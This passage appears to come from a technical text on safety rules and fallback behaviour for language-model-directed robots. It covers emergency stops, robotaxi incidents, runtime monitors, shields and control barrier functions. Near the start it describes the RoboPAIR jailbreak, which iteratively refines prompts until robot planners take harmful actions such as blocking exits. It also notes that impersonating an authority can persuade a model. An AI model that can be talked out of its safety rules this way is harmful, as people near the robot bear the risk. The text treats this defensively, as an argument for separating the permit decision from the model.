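A language model is useful for recognizing that "just go through the ward, it's urgent" is a request to suspend S2, but it shouldn't also decide whether to grant that request. If it does, anyone who can persuade the model can suspend a safety rule.

An attacker can automate the persuasion. Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboPAIR, an attack in which one language model writes a prompt for the robot's planner, a second scores the reply, and a third checks whether the resulting code would run on the robot. The first model uses the scores to improve its prompt and tries again. RoboPAIR got three robotic systems to perform harmful actions such as blocking emergency exits and delivering bombs. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

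The model also can't verify a speaker's identity from words alone, since anyone can type "I'm the ward manager." Many models in the care-robot test described earlier complied with harmful instructions even without a sophisticated attack.

A safer design gives the decision to a small, separate program. The language model can fill in a form with the rule, the reason and the route. The program checks the approver's badge or login against the hospital's list, and only this program can set "permit" to true. RoboGuard's separation of safety rules from user prompts serves a similar purpose.

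The small program can't judge whether a delivery is urgent enough to wake patients, so the ward manager has to decide, and she needs an accurate form to do so. A language model might write that the robot will pass "near" the ward when it will drive through. The planner should therefore supply the route and times directly, and the form should clearly mark the stated reason as the nurse's own claim.

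The same restriction should apply to facts that switch a rule off. If the model can mark the corridor as dry because someone said so, it can cancel S1 without requesting an exception. Only a sensor reading or an entry by authorised cleaning staff should change that part of the map.

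## Stopping as the default, and when stopping is unsafe

If the planner has no acceptable plan and nobody with authority grants an exception, the robot switches to a fallback behaviour, which for most robots is stopping.

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is dangerous mainly because it moves, so stopping it removes most of the danger. Stopping also requires no plan or information about where people are or why the task failed, so the arm can stop even when its camera, map or planner is faulty.

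Engineers can also verify a stop with a simple measurement. They run the arm at its highest speed with its heaviest load, trigger the stop and record how far the arm travels before it halts. To verify a fallback such as "move somewhere safe", they would have to test the robot's perception and planning in every kind of place where it might need to move.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The distances below are for a delivery robot travelling at 1 metre per second, assuming it decelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared under friction alone and at 2 metres per second squared when its motors slow it. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration.

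| Category | What happens | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts power to the motors at once | 1 m |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a halt, then lose power | 0.25 m |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a halt and keep their power | 0.25 m |

If a machine has no mechanical brakes that engage when the power goes, cutting the power at once (a category 0 stop) may not be the quickest way to stop it. But category 0 is the only stop category that works if the motor controller has failed.

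Pressing an emergency stop button must trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop, both of which leave the motors without power. A protective stop usually happens automatically, for example when someone steps into a robot arm's work area. The robot keeps its place in the program and can resume once the area is clear. Some protective stops leave the motors powered while a monitor checks that the robot stays still.

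### Rules that a motionless robot keeps

A robot standing in the pharmacy with its box locked satisfies S1, S2 and K, because each rule only forbids a state. A planner evaluated only on such rules can therefore get a perfect score by never moving.

Standing still can break a rule if something other than the robot can bring about the forbidden state. Suppose that on another evening the robot enters the quiet ward at 21:58 and needs 3 minutes to cross it. S2 takes effect at 22:00, while the robot is still inside. Continuing would break the rule for 1 minute, and turning back would break it for 2. If the robot stops and a porter takes 15 minutes to fetch it, it breaks the rule for at least 15 minutes.

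### Robots that need power to stay safe

A humanoid robot stands by constantly adjusting its joints. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, it can release about 530 joules by falling over, and cutting its power doesn't remove that energy. The time it takes to fall is roughly that of a pendulum balanced upside down:

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/l))

where θ₀ is the initial lean, g is gravity and l is the height of the centre of mass. A robot that is leaning by 2 degrees when the power goes reaches 30 degrees in about one second. If its knees give way, it may come down sooner.

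A category 2 stop would let the robot keep its balance, but not if the fault is in the balance controller. An emergency stop also has to end with the power off, so the robot would need to kneel or sit down first, which amounts to a long category 1 stop. If that takes 3 seconds, a person who pressed the button because the robot was crushing their hand has to wait that long for the power to go off.

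Existing standards don't cover this well. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. According to ISO, it will cover industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

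ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. A parallel European project, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, began in January 2026. The standard won't cover medical robots and will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it probably won't settle how a humanoid should stop in a hospital corridor.

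A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 20 metres hits the ground about 2 seconds later at roughly 70 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. The closest it can come to stopping in the air is hovering, which drains the battery. If it has 4 minutes of charge left and needs 90 seconds to land, it can hover for at most two and a half minutes before it has to start landing, and it needs a clear place to land.

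A stop can also leave a robot holding something. A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop a hot pan, while one that stays shut may trap somebody's fingers. A better fallback is to put the pan down on the nearest heatproof surface. A robot that is helping someone out of a chair should keep supporting them until they are seated or standing steadily. Its grip also needs a manual release, in case the robot fails before then.

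An otherwise harmless robot can create a hazard by stopping in the wrong place. Suppose an emergency exit lets 60 people through per minute and a stopped robot blocks half its width. If the flow also halves, 120 people need 4 minutes to get out instead of 2.

### The minimal risk condition

A self-driving car that stops in a junction creates a similar problem. J3016, SAE International's standard on driving automation, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. In some partly automated cars, a person has to take over and bring the car to that condition. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to reach it by itself, either by stopping in its lane or by getting out of traffic first.

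A car can meet the definition even if its software never compared the risks and picked the lowest, although the name suggests that it did. The definition also concerns the risk of a crash. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may be unlikely to crash, but it can still harm a patient by delaying help.

### Robotaxis and ambulances

On 14 August 2023, a city bus in San Francisco hit a man who later died in hospital. Two Cruise robotaxis had stopped near the scene. According to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023), the fire department blamed the two cars in a report for delaying the patient's transport and care. The department counted it among more than 70 cases in which self-driving cars had interfered with emergency responders.

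Cruise denied that its cars had impeded the ambulance. Its footage appeared to show one car leaving before the crew loaded the patient, and other vehicles, including another ambulance, passing the remaining car on the right. The patient's ambulance passed that car about 90 seconds after loading. Cruise said in a statement published in KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts* that the car had stopped to yield to responders who were directing traffic. If so, the car stopped to comply with a safety rule.

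City officials later weakened the accusation. Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* quotes a joint statement that the fire chief "has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs". The case is therefore poor evidence that a stopped robotaxi caused a death, although the ambulance crew did report a delay.

A clearer obstruction occurred in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, as ambulances drove to a mass shooting. A Waymo robotaxi stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ambulance had to find another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, climbed in and drove it to a parking garage. Waymo says this took less than three minutes.

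The local ambulance service told Axios that there had been no "significant impact to patient care" (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). But at a hearing on 29 April, covered by The Austin Chronicle, officials said that minutes after the first blockage, firefighters found four or five Waymo cars at a nearby intersection with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters used hand signals to direct the cars onwards through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

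A police lieutenant told the hearing that self-driving cars obey traffic signals more than officers' directions. An officer's directions normally take priority over a traffic light, so the cars may have failed to recognise the officers' gestures or ranked them too low. Waymo didn't attend and said it had already answered officials' questions in private briefings, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

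Wu and Lyu treat the Austin blockage as a deadlock between conflicting rules, and Axios similarly describes a car stuck between two conflicting actions. Neither account establishes whether the planner had no permitted move or was just slow to choose one. Relaxing a rule, as Wu and Lyu propose, would help only if the planner had no permitted move.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it's safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

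Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

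*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, firefighters had to move another car at the substation where the power cut began, and a third car blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, much of it on hold. One city employee's call lasted 53 minutes.

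Waymo and the city disagree about the extent of the problem. Waymo said it knew of two cars that responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four incidents in which responders had moved cars. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issues for the current rulemaking. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The authority's summary also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure is a count of stops, and only 829 cars were in the area.

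Of these road cases, the 40-minute delay is the strongest evidence that stopping can be dangerous, although the city's filing doesn't report what happened to the patient. It also shows why waiting for human help can work for one car and fail for a whole fleet. Suppose five remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 10 per minute. They can keep up with 8 requests per minute, but at 12 the queue grows by two cars every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 12 minutes.

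Stopped robotaxis can also block each other in. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving them in the right order. That is difficult if the company's software treats each car independently. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake could be worse, since hundreds of stopped robotaxis might obstruct responders.

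Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. These changes address blackouts, but another event that makes many cars request help at once could cause a similar backlog.

### When moving was worse

Pulling over instead of stopping in traffic can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi's software then misclassified the accident as a side impact and started to pull over. The car dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) and severely injured her.

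According to Cruise's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, one subsystem decided after a collision whether the car should pull out of traffic or stay where it was. The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software had failed to locate the pedestrian and was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car was.

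Cruise's disclosure of the incident was also disputed. Fortune reported that Cruise's early communication with some regulators mentioned the stop but not the dragging. According to Cruise's summary of an outside legal review, the company played, or tried to play, a video showing the dragging but didn't point it out aloud. The review found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators.

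Whether a car should move after a collision depends on the chance that someone is trapped underneath and on how harmful it is to stay. Suppose that moving with a person trapped is 1,000 times as harmful as leaving the car in its lane. Moving then has the lower expected harm only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.1%. If the software estimates that chance at 5%, the car should stay put. If an ambulance is waiting behind the car and staying becomes 20 times as harmful, the limit rises to only 2%, so the car should still stay put and get someone to look underneath it.

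The Cruise and Waymo cases are therefore compatible. Pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly detected what is around it, and after a collision it may not have. Moving on from a dark traffic signal with nobody near the wheels is much less risky, and staying there does more harm as traffic builds up.

### Designing a fallback

Before the robot goes into service, a designer can list the states it may be in, rate the harm of stopping in each, assign an alternative where stopping is too harmful, and decide what triggers the alternative.

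The harm from stopping depends on how long the robot stays stopped. Suppose hospital staff need 15 minutes to reach it, and the designer reuses the earlier weights of 10 points for each minute on the wet floor and 2 for each minute in the quiet ward. Stopping halfway along the wet corridor incurs 150 points, while driving for the remaining half minute incurs 5. Stopping halfway through the ward incurs 30 points, while driving out incurs 3.

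| State | Harm of stopping for 15 minutes | Fallback | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pharmacy | None | Stay there | No plan |
| In a wide, dry corridor | Low, because people can walk around it | Pull in to the wall and stop | No plan for 10 seconds |
| On a wet floor | 150 points | Drive slowly to the nearer dry end | No plan for 2 seconds |
| In the quiet ward at night | 30 points | Leave by the nearer door | No plan for 2 seconds |
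| In a fire doorway | Severe if there is a fire | Clear the doorway, then stop | No plan, at once |
| Touching a person | Usually less than the harm of moving | Cut power to the wheels and call for help | Contact sensor |

Several triggers can apply at once. If the robot bumps into someone in a fire doorway, one row requires it to move and another requires it to stay. The designer has to rank the triggers, and after the Cruise accident it makes sense to put contact with a person first. The robot should then stay where it is until someone at the scene has checked and released it.

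Each alternative also depends on certain parts of the robot. Driving out of the ward requires working motors, an accurate position estimate and sensors that can detect people. If the cameras have failed, the robot shouldn't drive out and needs a simpler fallback, such as stopping with its warning light on and calling a porter. For a wheeled robot, an immediate stop is usually the last fallback because it depends on the fewest parts.

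A separate monitor should trigger the fallback, because a planner that has crashed can't report that it has no plan. The planner can send a signal every second, and the monitor starts the fallback if 2 seconds pass without one. A very short limit would make the robot abandon deliveries whenever the planner paused briefly, while a long one would leave it standing in a doorway.

An untested alternative may be more dangerous than stopping. If a robot clears the doorway in 300 independent trials without a failure, the designer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because a robot that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trials have to include the conditions that make a fallback necessary, such as a blocked camera or a crowd.

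The designer should also check what happens when all the robots use their fallbacks at the same time. If the hospital's network fails and 12 robots pull over to the same corridor wall, they may leave no room for a bed to pass. The hospital could assign each robot its own parking place and store the list on every robot, so that they can find their places without the network.

### Duties to act

A robot that has stopped safely may still have something to do. If a patient falls in front of it, stopping prevents a collision but doesn't get the patient any help. A designer can write calling for help as a duty:

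G (fallen → F[0,1] called)

Whenever the robot detects that someone has fallen, it must call for help within 1 minute. A robot that stands still and does nothing breaks this rule.

Duties make conflicts more likely because the robot can no longer satisfy every constraint by doing nothing. The duty to clear the corridor for an emergency bed conflicts with S1, and it can also conflict with the requirement to stay put after touching someone. A duty to call for help causes fewer conflicts because the robot doesn't have to move, so it is a sensible first duty for a robot whose other fallbacks are limited. A duty to lift a fallen patient would require skills that a delivery robot doesn't have, and could injure the patient.

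False alarms are a problem even when the robot only calls staff. Suppose one in 10,000 people the robot passes has fallen, and its detector catches nearly every fall but wrongly reports one for 1% of everyone else. Staff would get about 100 false calls for each real one and would soon ignore them all. If the robot first asks "Are you all right?" and 95% of the people who haven't fallen answer yes within 15 seconds, only about 5 false calls remain for each real one. But a person who has fallen may say yes out of confusion or embarrassment, so the robot should call anyway if they are still on the floor.

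The call also has to reach a person. During the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers got through to a hotline and then waited on hold. The hospital's rule should therefore require a person to acknowledge the call. If nobody does so within a minute, the robot should try the next number on its list and sound an alarm.

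## Conflicts that arise while the robot is acting

A robot can set off with a plan that meets every requirement and find partway through that the plan no longer works.

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person steps in | A visitor stops in a narrow corridor | The robot can't pass and stay 0.5 metres away |
| A door closes | Someone shuts the fire door on Route A | The robot needs another route |
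| The battery drains | 12 minutes of charge remain for a 14-minute route | The robot can't reach the ward |
| Software infers a new rule | The camera reads an "isolation" sign on a door | The planned route now crosses a forbidden room |
| An assumption fails | The plan relies on someone opening a staff door within 3 minutes, and nobody comes | The plan's guarantee no longer holds |

New rules can appear mid-task in systems like RoboGuard, which generates its rules from the robot's current map. They may appear when it is unsafe for the robot to stop partway through a task, such as when a stove is on.

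### What a monitor can report

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the robot's behaviour against its requirements while the robot works. After each event, it reports whether each requirement is met, broken or still open. T is met when the robot arrives within 10 minutes and broken if that time passes before it arrives. S1 is broken if the robot drives onto a wet floor, which could happen at any moment, so it otherwise stays open until the trip ends.

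No finite record of a robot's behavior can prove that it will or won't meet some requirements, such as always returning to the pharmacy again. For such requirements, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the three verdicts with a prediction and a confidence score. The prediction is guaranteed to become correct eventually, but this could take a long time.

A monitor is also limited by its sensors. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines the verdict by what an observer can know from its observations. If the robot's floor sensor fails, the monitor may have to report that S1 is still open even though the robot is standing in a puddle.

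### Warning before the robot breaks a rule

A stronger check tests whether any continuation can still succeed. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) describes a monitor that uses a model of how the system moves to report a violation as soon as no sequence of commands could satisfy the STL formula. Its example is a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop in time. A delivery robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. If it detects a wet patch 0.2 metres ahead, it hasn't broken S1 yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so by braking.

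This check also helps with deadlines. Suppose it is before 22:00 and the floors are dry, so Routes A and C are both allowed. The robot takes Route A and reaches a closed fire door at minute 3. If it goes back to the pharmacy and takes Route C, it will arrive at minute 13. An ordinary monitor leaves T undecided until minute 10. The stronger check reports the failure at minute 3, which gives the nurse 7 more minutes to arrange something else.

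Han and colleagues prove that their monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violations, but their proof assumes that the model predicts each movement exactly. A model of a real robot among people can't do that.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a model of what the robot is supposed to do. In its example, a rover inspects radiation levels in a simulated nuclear waste store and must abort its mission if it finds a high level. After a high reading, the monitor reported that the rover could no longer complete the mission, two events before the rover announced that it was aborting.

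If the rover does something that the model doesn't allow, such as continuing its inspection after a high reading, the monitor returns a separate verdict, "reject". The predictions no longer apply, because they depend on the rover following the model.

The check averaged 1.84 milliseconds per event for the rover, but it slows sharply as models grow. In tests on densely connected models, it took about 0.3 milliseconds per event with 10 states and about 700 milliseconds with 200 states, plus six and a half minutes of preparation. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.7 metres in 700 milliseconds, nearly three times its stopping distance.

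### Keeping a way out

Avoiding states with no safe continuation is better than detecting them. A planning method is recursively feasible if, whenever it finds an acceptable plan, it can find another at the next step.

A controller that plans only 2 seconds ahead may choose a plan that is safe for those 2 seconds but ends with the robot driving at full speed towards a wall just past where the plan ends. One remedy is to require every plan to end in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as standing still in a wide corridor.

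In the fire door example, the robot can fall back on Route C only during the first minute and a half. If it turns back after x minutes, it needs another x minutes to return and 7 for Route C, so 2x + 7 must be at most 10. It should therefore check the door's status by minute 1.5 or take Route C from the start. Going ahead without checking may be a reasonable risk for a routine delivery, because the worst result is a late arrival.

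A designer shouldn't let the robot take the same risk with a safety rule. If the robot can detect wet patches only 0.2 metres ahead, it should drive at no more than √(2 × 2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.89 metres per second, so it can always stop in time. The guarantee covers only the events in the model, and someone may still spill water directly under the robot.

### Shields for a robot directed by a language model

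A shield is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would leave the robot no safe way to continue. The look-ahead in Safety Chip searches only the rule automaton, while shield synthesis also models the environment as an opponent and computes in advance which actions keep the robot safe whatever the environment does.

Rodríguez and Sánchez built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot in *SafeTap* (presented at the knowledge representation conference KR 2026). The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into a string of bits that describes the gait, speed, turning and posture. Another string describes the terrain, slope, nearby obstacles, wind and battery. The rules limit speed to level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground, forbid galloping on steep slopes and forbid jumping when the battery is low.

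Before the robot starts, software solves the game against the environment and stores the solution as a state machine, called a shield. At each step, the shield reads the sensors and the proposed action. It allows the action if the next state would be safe and otherwise substitutes another.

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 scenarios, each lasting 20 simulated seconds, with three sources of commands.

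| Source of commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, given explanations of the shield's corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the robot broke a rule about once per scenario. The shield used an average of 0.095 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. The paper also reports that the language model's translation took under 4 milliseconds, which is surprisingly fast for a large model, so the total time may be much longer on a real robot.

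The method guarantees zero violations here, because the experiment counted violations of the same rules that the shield enforced. The shield's effect on the task is more informative. In a separate test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield intervened about 7% of the time, and the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. In longer runs with the language-model planner, feeding explanations back to the planner cut repeated unsafe proposals by about 59%.

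In these rules, "speed" is part of the command, so the shield can lower it from 12 to 3 in one 20-millisecond step. A real robot can't slow down that quickly, so it would have to start slowing before it reached the slippery ground. Rodríguez and Sánchez acknowledge that they have tested the shield only in simulation and that sensor noise and contact with the ground still need work.

A shield also can't resolve a conflict between rules, such as clearing the corridor for an emergency bed and staying off wet floors. With a model that includes this situation, the hospital could learn before deployment that no shield exists and decide which rule takes priority.

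### A learned guardrail with a fallback policy

Shield synthesis needs a discrete model of the world, which is hard to write for a system that works from text or images. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead trained a guardrail called ReGuard by trial and error in a simulator. It is based on the value

V = max over policies (min over time ℓ(s))

where ℓ(s) is the distance from the current state s to failure, such as a collision. V is the smallest distance that will occur if the system does its best to stay safe. If V is negative, no safe continuation exists. V is therefore like the robustness score of an "always" requirement under the best available plan.

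ReGuard estimates this value for each proposed action. If the estimate is zero or less, a fallback policy chooses a different action. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, learns both the monitor and the fallback policy.

In the main test, a simulated car moved at constant speed and had to steer around obstacles. The guardrail received only a text description of the scene and controlled the car throughout.

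| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than the untrained models, which newer ones have since replaced, but its 18.8% failure rate is far too high for a robot among people. It also overestimated how often it could recover, flagging only 56% of the proposed actions after which its fallback policy would have failed.

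Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. They paired it with a fallback policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of trials when it controlled the car throughout. The combination didn't substantially improve the success rate, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for the fallback policy to recover. Designers should therefore build the two together, so that the alarm comes while the fallback policy can still recover.

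### Control barrier functions

Many robots have another safety layer that adjusts their movements several times a second. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) combines a language-model planner, a second model that gives safety feedback, and a safety layer of this kind based on control barrier functions.

A control barrier function, h, is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a rule to stay 0.5 metres from a person, h can be the distance minus 0.5. The controller must satisfy

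dh/dt ≥ −αh

which limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. If α is 1 per second and the robot has 0.3 metres to spare, it may approach a stationary person at up to 0.3 metres per second. With 0.1 metres to spare, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. A solver chooses the command closest to the planner's command that satisfies this condition for every barrier.

*Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) notes that a robot that can set its velocity directly can always satisfy fixed barriers by standing still. Standing still may not be enough when something else moves.

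Suppose a person stands in front of the robot while porters push a bed towards it from behind at 1 metre per second, and the robot has no room to move aside. It must stay at least 0.5 metres from both. With α = 1, the person's barrier sets a maximum forward speed and the bed's barrier sets a minimum.

| Situation | Person's barrier | Bed's barrier | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m to spare in front, 0.4 m behind | At most 0.3 | At least 0.6 | None |
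| 0.7 m to spare in front, 0.4 m behind | At most 0.7 | At least 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| As above, but the robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s | At most 0.7 | At least 0.6 | None |
| 0.7 m and 0.4 m, with a 0.1 m/s margin added to each barrier | At most 0.6 | At least 0.7 | None |

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that certain groups of barriers always leave a permitted command, but it assumes unlimited inputs. Motor limits can therefore rule out every command even when the barriers are compatible. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that extra margins for uncertainty can make two compatible barriers incompatible, which is the problem in the last row.

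### What slack variables give away

To get a command anyway, engineers often add a slack variable δ to each barrier and penalize its use:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ

In the table's first situation, the two slacks must add up to at least 0.3 metres per second to close the gap between the limits. If the solver minimises the sum of their squares, each slack is 0.15 and the robot drives forward at 0.45 metres per second. If the penalty on the person's slack is nine times as large, the robot drives at 0.33 metres per second and violates the bed's barrier more. The penalties rank the two rules, as the weights do in a minimum-violation planner.

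With slack, the solver returns a command, but safety is no longer guaranteed. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes this point about slack in general. In the example, the robot has 0.7 metres to spare in total, and whatever it does, this shrinks by 1 metre per second until the porters slow down. If they don't slow down within 0.7 seconds, the robot will be too close to the person or the bed.

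*Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026), which applies barriers to generative models instead of robots, treats the need for slack as a sign that the function isn't a true barrier for the problem. Its relaxed barrier method sometimes violated the constraints.

Designers can limit the harm from relaxing constraints by choosing which ones to relax. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) concerns robot boats that wind and currents can push too close together. It adds slack only to the constraints that make the problem infeasible, and penalizes that slack heavily so that the boats move apart quickly. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) relaxes barriers but never the physical input limits, since a command beyond those limits would be useless.

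Slack can also hide a conflict from the rest of the software, because the solver always returns a command. The controller should report any slack above zero on a safety barrier so the planner can look for another route or call a person. The allowances in Wu and Lyu's driving method need the same reporting.

### When "always" is already false

Once the robot has been on a wet floor, the formula "always, not on wet floor" is false for the whole trip. It is false whether the robot leaves immediately or stays all night, so the planner can no longer use it to rank leaving above staying.

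Adding the rule "if S1 holds and the robot is on a wet floor, leave" would not solve the problem, because the rule would never take effect. Governatori (2014) explains why rules of this form fail in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. The "always" in S1 includes the present moment, so S1 can't hold while the robot is on a wet floor, and the rule's condition is a contradiction.

Deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions, has a better tool in the contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when another obligation has been broken. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent must keep a medicine cabinet full and must order more if it isn't. Laws contain such rules too. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives the example of the duty to take corrective action in Article 20 of the Act.

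These obligations are hard to translate into temporal logic. Governatori defines an operator ⊗, where A ⊗ B is true if A always holds, or if A fails at some moment and B holds then or later. But if B is "leave the wet floor", a robot that leaves once satisfies the formula even if it later returns and stays there.

His privacy-law example also shows a problem with representing permissions. If software represents "the robot may enter the ward" as "the robot eventually enters the ward", a robot that enters without permission makes the formula true and so appears to have permission. Keeping "permit" as a separate statement, as in the formula for overrides, avoids this.

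### A spill in the quiet ward

Suppose the ward manager has permitted the robot to pass through the quiet ward before 22:20, and it enters at 22:15. At 22:16, someone knocks over a jug and water spreads under the robot. The permission still covers S2, but the robot is now violating S1. The nearest dry floor is 10 seconds behind the robot, and the dry floor ahead is 30 seconds away.

| Action | Time on wet floor | Leaves the ward | Medicine arrives |
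|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until the floor dries, then continue | 30 min | 22:48 | 22:49 |
| Go back and take Route B | 10 s | 22:17 | 22:34 |
| Go forward | 30 s | 22:18 | 22:19 |

Stopping is the worst choice because it keeps the robot on the wet floor longest, and the permission expires while the robot is still in the ward.

The rule "if on a wet floor, leave by the shortest dry way" sends the robot back, and the medicine arrives 14 minutes after the 22:20 deadline. A designer could instead write

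G (wet → F[0,0.5] ¬wet)

which requires the robot to leave within half a minute each time it finds itself on a wet floor. This rule allows both directions, so the planner can go forward and meet the deadline. The shortest way out is better if people are walking through the water, while the time limit is better if the medicine is urgent and the way ahead is clear.

The time limit mustn't replace S1, or the robot could plan to drive through any puddle that takes less than 30 seconds to cross. Once the robot reaches dry floor, the software should log the breach and restart S1 for the rest of the trip.

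The robot may also fail to follow the second rule, for example because its wheels slip. A designer can add a third rule requiring the robot to stay still, switch on its warning light and call staff if it can't leave in time.

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested a contrary-to-duty rule on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is normally forbidden, but if the cube is there anyway, the rule changes the goal to the nearest legal cell. In one experiment, they added a new rule while the arm was working, which put the arm in violation. The contrary-to-duty rule repaired the violation without lowering the task's success rate.

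The main experiment showed that compliance with such rules depends on perception. A planner that rejected plans it predicted would break the law complied in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as one that ignored the law. Adding a margin for errors in the cube's estimated position raised compliance to 88.7%. A contrary-to-duty rule also depends on perception, because a robot that doesn't detect the water under it won't start to leave.

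### Repairing a controller with a language model

Sometimes the robot can't continue without a new ability. In an example from *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a factory robot carries a cup between two tables and must not bring an empty cup into a certain area. Its controller is built on the assumption that the cup's status changes only on a table. But the cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it towards that area, and none of the robot's programmed movements lets it turn back.

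INPROVF combines a language model with formal checks. The language model describes the map and the existing controller in English. After an assumption fails, the model proposes new skills and specifies the conditions before, during and after each movement. The software relaxes the failed assumption, adds the skills and checks whether the specification is realizable. If it isn't, the software computes a counterstrategy and turns it into feedback in English, such as which safety rule a skill would break. The language model then tries again, for up to five rounds. In the cup example, one successful repair sends the robot back to the first table, where it waits for someone to refill the cup.

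Meng and colleagues tested INPROVF on 12 failed assumptions, three times each, using o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The cases included a box blocking the way to a folding table and a patient unexpectedly entering an emergency room. INPROVF found a repair in 35 of 36 runs (97.2%). The success rate fell to 72.2% without feedback from the formal checks and to 55.6% without the English descriptions.

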